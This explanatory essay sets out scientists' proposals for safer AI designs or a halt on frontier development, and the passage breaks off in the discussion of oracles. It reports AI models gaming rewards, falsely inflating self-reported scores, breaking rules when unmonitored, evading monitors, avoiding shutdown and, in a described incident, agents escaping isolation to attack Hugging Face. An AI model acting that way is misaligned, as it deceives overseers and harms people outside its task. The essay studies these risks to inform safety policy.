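# Safer AI designs or a halt to frontier development: two remedies proposed by scientists who warn of catastrophe

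## What danger are the two remedies meant to avert?

Several of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern artificial intelligence believe that it could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Some propose a design remedy, which is to build a different kind of AI that lacks whatever makes the present kind dangerous. Others demand a halt to some defined part of the work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). A number of them want both.

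Some industry leaders share this fear. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most prominent academic researchers, also signed it.

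### What an agent is and how companies train one

Most of the danger these scientists describe comes from agents, which are AI systems that choose actions to bring about goals in the world. For example, a program is an agent if it is told to fill a vacancy and then searches for candidates, writes to them and books the interviews, while a program that estimates tomorrow's rainfall is not.

Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop a safer kind of AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he describes how companies make today's agents. They begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to imitate an enormous quantity of human writing, plus images and video. The network gains broader knowledge than any one person has. It also picks up patterns of goal-directed behavior, because the people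 who wrote the text were pursuing goals.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model makes an attempt, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers reward correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, which teaches the model to reason at length before it answers. They also reward completed tasks, which turns the model into an agent. In alignment training, developers reward responses that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts the raters would approve of.

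### Why the training may produce unwanted goals

No one writes a goal into the model during this process. It produces a network that behaves as if it were pursuing whatever earned reward. (Bengio describes this with words like "seek" and "try", which he says are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.) The trouble starts when what earned reward differs from what the developer wanted.

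*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls one such gap goal misspecification. Nobody can list every unacceptable outcome, so any stated goal has loopholes, much as a tax code does, and a more capable system is better at finding them. Flattery is a mild example, because developers reward models for winning approval and people often approve of hearing what they want to hear. Goal misgeneralization is a separate failure that can occur even when the stated goal is perfect. For example, a model might be trained to fix programs, with another program checking its fixes. As long as the checker is right, a model that has learned to fix programs will look identical to one that has learned to satisfy the checker, and the difference will appear only later, in use.

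Another argument concerns instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. A system that is switched off can't complete tasks, so training on ordinary work could produce a tendency to avoid shutdown. The same training could produce a tendency to acquire money, computing power or access. Bengio and colleagues also point to a theoretical result about agents that could seize control of the mechanism that issues their rewards. If that is feasible, an agent would maximize its reward by taking over the mechanism and then staying in operation to protect it.

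Why would developers not simply punish bad behavior until it stopped? Bengio, Metger and Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, answer with an analysis of incentives. Suppose that an agent earns reward for finishing a mission and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In simplified form, breaking the rule pays whenever

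*g* > *p* × *c*

where *g* is the extra reward that the violation brings, *p* the chance that the monitor notices and *c* the penalty. Some invented numbers show how this plays out. If a violation adds 10 points, the penalty is 50 and the monitor catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty is only 5, and training will push the model toward the violation. The developer can raise the penalty to 200, which brings the expected penalty to 20 and makes compliance the better policy. But *p* does not stay put. More training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, and once the monitor catches only one violation in forty, breaking the rule pays again. On this analysis more training can mean less safety.

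*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) extends the argument by comparing two models. One follows the rules everywhere, and the other follows them only where someone would notice a violation. Neither receives a penalty in training, but the second earns additional reward from its unnoticed violations. Training therefore favors the second model, and the developer cannot tell from the training records which of the two it has.

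The warning has some experimental support. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared models before and after training for task reward. On a task involving computing resources, the trained model did more genuine work, but it also broke the rules for gain far more often when they restricted its access. On another task, where the reward depended on the model's own reports of its repairs, the reported score rose almost to the maximum while the actual repairs got worse. Trained models also committed violations on some tasks where the untrained versions had committed none.

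That is good evidence that reward training can teach a system to break rules when doing so earns reward. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would permanently escape human control, because that conclusion extrapolates a long way from small tasks to very capable agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence and recommends continued monitoring and research. Bengio presents the explanations above as hypotheses. He and his colleagues still argue for acting as a precaution, on the grounds that nobody has shown the scenarios to be impossible, their likelihood is unknown and the harm would be extreme. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers gave a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence, meaning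 AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Loss of control, misuse and concentration of power

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, names three global threats from AI: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. In misuse, an AI system does what its user asks, but the user, such as a terrorist, intends harm. In concentration of power, the system works as its owner intends, and the owner, a company or government, becomes too powerful for anyone else to check. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

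Loss of control covers more than AI systems rebelling against people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as AI operating outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control", which includes both systems that actively undermine control and people who passively hand it over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. That heading fits the active kind better than cases where the software works as intended and people gradually let it decide everything.

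Neither remedy covers all three threats equally well. The design remedies aim mainly at loss of control. A perfectly obedient system would be an excellent tool for a terrorist or an aspiring dictator, and even a system with no goals could explain how to make a pathogen unless something blocked the answer. A halt on more capable models would slow the growth of all three threats, since each increases with capability. But it would do little about what people can already do with existing models, and whoever enforced it would hold considerable power.

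### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped the isolation the company had set up and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, later counted roughly 700 agents in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

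By the Singapore definition, this was not loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents. They were also running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. Still, the incident changed the debate, because a leading developer had now documented in its own systems the sort of behavior that skeptics could previously treat as a thought experiment. Bengio, Metger and Baum trace the attack to reward optimization, which makes it an argument for training AI differently. Advocates of a halt can equally argue that a company that cannot contain its current agents should not build stronger ones. OpenAI itself wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed".

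A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, staff of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that company co-founders and chief scientists increasingly champion a campaign once led by skeptics and academics. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that by late September executives from three of the companies were briefing the Security Council, amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control.

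### Two families of remedy

At a meeting at the UN that same month, Bengio said that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it to act, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). A design remedy addresses the goal, while a halt limits the capability. Cybersecurity and human monitoring address the surroundings. Bengio considers them necessary but thinks it "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get past them if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved.

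Scientists have proposed three main safer designs. Bengio's Scientist AI would explain data and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Russell's proposal would still build an agent, but one that is uncertain about what people want and so has a reason to ask and to accept correction. Guaranteed safe AI, which the computer scientist David "davidad" Dalrymple and a large group of co-authors proposed in 2024, would require a mathematical case that a system stays within stated bounds of harm. All three are research programs more than products, though funding is now substantial. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026.

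Proposals for a halt vary in what they would stop and for how long. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, organized both a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and a 2025 statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for an international stop. Limits are binding restrictions on what AI anyone may build or how fast, and a halt is the strongest of them. Milder limits include licensing and a duty to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. In one speech to the Security Council, Bengio asked for both of these milder limits and for AI that is "safe by design".

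| Figure | Design remedy backed | Halt backed |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientist AI; guaranteed safe AI | 2023 pause; 2025 prohibition |
| Stuart Russell | Assistants unsure of human wishes; guaranteed safe AI | 2023 pause; 2025 prohibition |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI with something like a mother's concern for people | 2025 prohibition |
| Max Tegmark | Guaranteed safe AI | 2023 pause; 2025 prohibition |
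| David Dalrymple | Guaranteed safe AI | No prominent call for one |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None as a substitute for a halt | International stop |
| Nate Soares | None as a substitute for a halt | International stop |

Four of the seven appear in both columns, so the remedies are better described as rivals than the people are. The remedies conflict in one respect, because a government that has more confidence in a safe design may see less reason to halt development.

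The seven disagree largely about three forecasts. The first is whether anyone can find a design that is safe and still capable enough to be worth having. Bengio says that alignment is solvable, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the research to come far too late unless development stops. The second is whether companies would use such a design, given that the petition's signatories say no single laboratory is in a position to slow down alone. The third is whether there is enough time to finish the work before somebody builds a system that nobody can switch off.

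## What would a halt stop, and why demand one?

People who call for a halt want to stop different things. Four demands have drawn the most attention since 2023. The mildest is only for the means to slow down later, while the most ambitious would put most of the world's AI chips under international inspection, possibly for decades.

### Four demands

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Elon Musk. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed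 one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the idea of a pause came too early in 2023. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

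The institute's next demand had no end date. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is one sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will happen "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. About 65,000 people signed within weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The press release, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell alongside people who agree on little else, such as Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. (The institute's website now dates the release March 2026, five months after the statement appeared.)

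The signatories did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, or how an inspector would recognize a project that breaks it. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. That definition describes a finished system, so a developer planning a training run can't be sure whether the result will fit it. Hardin quotes Russell playing down the word "prohibition" and calling the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

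A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty for such a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes numerical limits, inspectors and penalties.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition by employees of AI companies, 1,386 signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. They warn that such research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories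 are not yet asking anyone to slow down, so a person can sign while opposing a halt, as Amodei does.

| Demand | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories refused | Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Musk and others |
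| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not specified | Bengio, Hinton, Russell and about 65,000 others |
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | A coalition led by the United States and China | Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
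| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No period | The US government would support an international effort to build the tools | 1,386 employees of AI companies |

### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, they limit the amount of computation that goes into training instead. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. The draft has three bands:

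- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must first hand over its training code and give officials access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, the developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and officials can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

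The halt would cap training below the level developers have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the ceiling, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ operations. The ceiling is low to leave a margin for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computation. Officials could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

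A limit on training means little if nobody knows where the chips are. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. The number 16 fits the training bands. Running at half of their top speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and

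10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching 10²⁴ on the same chips would take two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore enter the range that requires approval, but would need much longer to reach the range that the treaty bans. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

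The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. That looks feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines they require.

Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. Inference, or running a finished model, would remain legal, so inspectors would need to tell it apart from training. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun work that the operator has declared. The task is easier because training, at least with the methods of 2025, moves much more data between chips than inference does. Chips joined by slow cables can still run a model but are of little use for training a large one. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were being used for training, operators would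 have to switch them off.

The restrictions on research are the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a run that once took 10²⁴ operations would take only

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

and this falls below 10²² after a little more than four years. If research continued at that rate, developers could then build today's forbidden models without asking anyone. The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites and on faster AI chips. It leaves most research on specific applications alone, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The authors think this is manageable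 because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

The United States and China would make up the initial governing council. Either could block a new policy or veto a decision of the technical body that runs the inspections. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a state or group pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then turn to "other means at their disposal", which seems to leave room for sabotage or military force.

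Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this does not exist. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures between governments and adding obligations as concern grows.

The draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, its drafters judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed progress toward superintelligence just by running. They warned that if models could automate AI research, inspectors would have to police inference too, which would be more invasive and might become impossible. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need the inference controls that the drafters hoped to avoid.

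### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. Scher and colleagues reach a similar policy from a more cautious starting point. The shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.
2. The first serious failure may be irreversible, so developers cannot count on learning from it.
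3. No proposed safer design is close to ready.
4. Companies and countries will keep moving toward superintelligence unless a binding rule stops all of them.
5. Therefore governments should stop its development until somebody can show how to do it safely.

**Does anyone know how to make superintelligence safe?** Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that the answer at present is no. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed even at easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into producing forbidden material. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

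Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger premise, though, because a system that nobody knows how to make safe will not necessarily kill everyone. Scher and colleagues avoid this gap by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Like Bengio, they rely on surveys of researchers. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from superhuman AI at 10% or more. These figures are opinions, not measured failure rates, but nobody has a better-founded estimate showing that the risk is negligible.

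Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. He argues that it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes that the right choices can make the risk very small. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who claims that doom is certain, but it is less of an answer to Scher and colleagues, who doubt that developers under competitive pressure will make those choices or know which ones are right.

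**Would the first failure be irreversible?** Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its accidents. A superintelligence that escaped control could prevent people from correcting it, and then nobody could apply what the failure taught. There is no direct evidence for this, and there could hardly be any before it happened. The limited evidence from weaker systems points to failures that people can survive. OpenAI stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the incident persuaded many people in the industry to take more care.

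Much depends on the size of the gap between the worst failure people can recover from and the first one they cannot. If capabilities grow gradually, there may be several warnings of increasing severity. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible but probably recoverable. If automated research instead takes AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, there may be no intermediate accident to learn from. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where recovery is no longer possible, which would make earlier warnings less informative than they seem. The premise is only that the failure *may* be irreversible, which seems hard to reject.

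Supporters of safer AI designs mostly agree that none is nearly ready. Bengio said in the October 2025 press release that scientists must still determine how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". No developer has yet shown that any of the three main designs works for a system as capable as today's frontier models.

Some AI companies also hope to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to create. In either case, the people using them would need good reason to trust research by systems whose own trustworthiness is in question. These objections show that the plan is risky, but not that it would fail. AI that speeds up all research could in principle lead to a safer design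 years sooner.

Even a finished design for safer AI would not satisfy people who want a halt. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues that if one brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would prevent a different company or country from going ahead without it.

The people running the AI race say it will continue without a binding rule. The petition warns about competition, and Scher and colleagues report that Musk has justified his own participation by saying that it would all happen without him.

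The premises make a good case that nobody should build a superintelligence soon, but a weaker one for banning every training run above 10²⁴ operations, since models well above that line have been in use for years without a catastrophe. The argument for such a low limit is that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. Scher and colleagues therefore want a limit well below any level that looks dangerous, and they want it before somebody trains a dangerous model, because afterward governments would have to control a system that already exists.

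Amodei accepts that the race is too fast and that the methods are immature, but he still rejects a halt. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, partly because they can learn much more from studying today's models than from those of 2023. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough. The two sides differ on a halt largely because they disagree about how long the safety research will take, and neither has strong evidence for its estimate.

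### Would rivals keep to it?

If only cautious countries observed a halt, the others would take the lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of any way to enforce a deal.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next country caught up, likely in a couple of years. They therefore want a treaty that nearly every country joins.

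Whether China or the United States would keep to such a treaty depends partly on whether their leaders believe a superintelligence could be controlled. If both governments think it will obey whoever builds it, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it either wins or avoids losing. If both think it will obey nobody, racing wins them nothing, and each would rather stop as long as the other stops too. Miotti relies on this reasoning when claiming that no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, itself included. But this reasoning resolves the worry about defection only if leaders are convinced of the danger. A government that puts the risk at 10% and the prize at world dominance might well decide to race.

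### Could anyone verify it?

Large data centers are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 H100 chips and can probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, though their limit is 16. They rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers to detect smaller sites. Chips with built-in monitoring could eventually replace on-site inspectors, but they use an estimate of two to five years for developing secure versions.

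Nuclear treaties are a mixed precedent. Inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities under them, which shows that intrusive verification is possible on a large scale, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures. Scher and colleagues, however, hold that a single superintelligence built in secret would be comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so their treaty would have to work better than the best-known treaty it imitates. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties.

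Verification also gets harder over time because chips and algorithms keep improving. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. People who want a halt take this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to doubt that a halt could last for decades, unless the restrictions on research work much better than similar rules usually do.

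### What would people give up?

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is even partly right, a long halt would lead to many preventable deaths.

Supporters of a halt answer that current models would stay in use and that developers could still build specialized tools for medicine, energy and science. They add that a halt would delay the benefits of superintelligence, whereas extinction would eliminate them. That is a fair point about humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help people who are ill now and would die during the halt. Some of the benefits may also come only from the general-purpose systems that the treaty would forbid. Scher and colleagues list these lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. A halt looks worthwhile if the risk of extinction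 is anywhere near 10% and a halt would remove most of it, but much less so if the risk is tiny or the halt would probably fail.

### Who would hold the power?

A body that inspects data centers, approves training runs and tracks researchers could become a tool of repression, particularly if two governments control it. Scher and colleagues concede the danger and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence would gain unrivaled power, and between one and ten people might control it.

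The comparison is slightly at odds with the rest of their case, because if current methods can't produce an obedient superintelligence, nobody will command one. But they do not claim to be certain that current methods can't, and companies with very capable AI could gain a great deal of power well before superintelligence.

### Would progress surge afterward?

If a halt stops only large training runs, factories will keep making chips and researchers will keep improving algorithms, so developers can make the postponed advances all at once when it ends. If algorithms alone tripled training efficiency each year, training would be about 1.7 times as efficient after six months and 243 times as efficient after five years. A sudden jump would be more dangerous than steady growth, because it would skip the smaller failures that might have served as warnings.

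The 2023 letter was open to this objection in principle, though little progress would have built up during a six-month pause. The draft agreement deals with it better because it restricts research on algorithms and chips as well as training, allows the council to cap chip production, and lets officials raise the limits gradually. Some progress would still build up, since chip production could continue for permitted uses and secret research would probably continue somewhere.

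### Where leaders stood in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies came out in favor of slowing down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would welcome a slower pace (ABC News, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026).

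Amodei writes that pacing means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators the chance to confirm it, not stopping model training or technical progress. He committed Anthropic to letting such evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's suggestions for international agreements, from easiest to hardest to agree on: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing of models before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. By November, he was proposing legislation that would include such a speed limit, while calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

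The companies' incentives have changed less than their statements. Any of them could slow down immediately without a law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for very large stock market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea within a day. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (NPR, 2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as too divided to act and China as pursuing its own approach to governing AI.

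The White House took some smaller steps that autumn. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord recommending that the whole industry adopt measures similar to his embedded evaluators. Support for a prohibition came from lawmakers. Miotti counts more than 150 in Britain and Canada who have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban. The draft treaty depends on agreement from Washington and Beijing, and neither had accepted a halt.

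## How would a non-agentic Scientist AI work?

Bengio wants to build a general-purpose AI system, called Scientist AI, that makes predictions without preferring any outcome. It would estimate how likely a pandemic is, or what a proposed action would lead to, in the way a climate model can forecast a drought without having any preference for wet or dry years. The design would remove the misaligned goal while keeping the system's capability.

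### The 2025 proposal

Bengio and colleagues described a system with two parts in February 2025, in the paper where they also warned about misspecified goals. A world model generates theories about what causes what and weighs each by how well it explains the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaging over the theories instead of relying only on the highest-weighted one.

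Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's fever is malaria. One theory, with a weight of 70%, makes malaria 90% likely, and a rival with a weight of 30% makes it 20% likely. The machine returns

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

or 69%. A system that committed itself to the leading theory would have returned 90%, and overconfidence of that sort is dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic.

The proposal lists three uses. Scientists could ask the system for hypotheses and help designing experiments to test them. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm a proposed action or answer could cause and blocks it if the risk is too high. Researchers could use it to help build more capable AI safely, including superintelligence, a job the proposal calls particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

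Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause loss of control only if it combines intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to output a probability. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its answers would move closer to the single correct probability. Bengio expects AI systems trained with rewards to become less safe as their computing power grows.

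*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations that the 2025 paper leaves out and explains more exactly how to train the system.

### Separating what people claim from what is true

A model that learns by imitating human text can pick up people's lies and mistakes along with their goals. The 2026 design therefore starts by rewriting the training data so that every entry is true. Even when a claim on the internet is uncertain, as most are, a record of who made it can be true. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than containing the bare claim. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They reserve the plain factual form for direct measurements, proven statements, the outputs of programs that somebody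 has run, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

The distinction has two purposes. During training, the model learns to explain why an author expressed a fear of death instead of learning to copy the sentence. Afterward, a user can ask a question in the factual form and get an estimate of what is true instead of a guess at what people would say.

Verified facts about politics or psychology are scarce, so most would come from mathematics, computing and the hard sciences. Bengio told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that these facts mainly serve to teach the system the factual form. The system would then have to apply that form to subjects where it has seen only claims. Nobody has shown that this works. The 2026 paper also specifies what the rewriting must achieve but offers no finished program for doing it.

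### The Explainer and the Predictor

The system's core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and returns the probability that *y* is true given *x*, written *Q*(*y* | *x*). It can answer immediately or work with a second component, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes sets of unobserved statements that might help explain a case, much as a mathematician sketches a proof before judging a conjecture. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over several sets.

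One rule prevents the system from falling back into imitation. Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must then assign a probability to the claim being true.

Some invented numbers show what this does. A company announces that its new drug works. Suppose the Predictor starts at 20% that the drug works, and that the company would make the announcement 95% of the time if it did and 90% of the time if it did not. The probability after the announcement is

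(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

so the announcement changes almost nothing. Suppose an independent hospital then reports success, which it would do 80% of the time for a working drug and 10% of the time for a useless one. The probability rises to about 68%. A thousand websites that copied the company's announcement would add nothing, because the announcement already explains them.

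Wiblin, the podcast's host, objected that current models rarely endorse conspiracy theories, no matter how often people repeat them online. Bengio agreed but said that models do absorb errors and prejudices that most people share. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the true explanation because one fact about the world can account for many scattered claims. They list this as an assumption to test in experiments.

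### What training rewards

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from a broad set of beliefs and updating them on all the data:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *P*₀ is the starting belief, or prior, which favors simple theories, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* rewritten records. Training lowers a penalty *J*(*Q*) that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every question.

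Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for questions this broad, but training can still penalize answers that contradict the data or one another. For example, if the Predictor gives a 30% chance of a drought and a 50% chance of famine given a drought, it must give a 15% chance of both. Any other figure would contradict the first two, even if no one knows the true odds.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on the effects of those answers. Such a predictor can still be wrong, because its data or computing power may be limited.

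### Consequence invariance

Researchers have long considered building an oracle, a machine that only answers questions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier thinkers assumed they would have to train one by rewarding the accuracy of its future predictions. A capable system with that reward has an incentive to change the world. It might mislead people into giving it more computing power, or make the world much easier to predict by simplifying it, for example by eliminating people.

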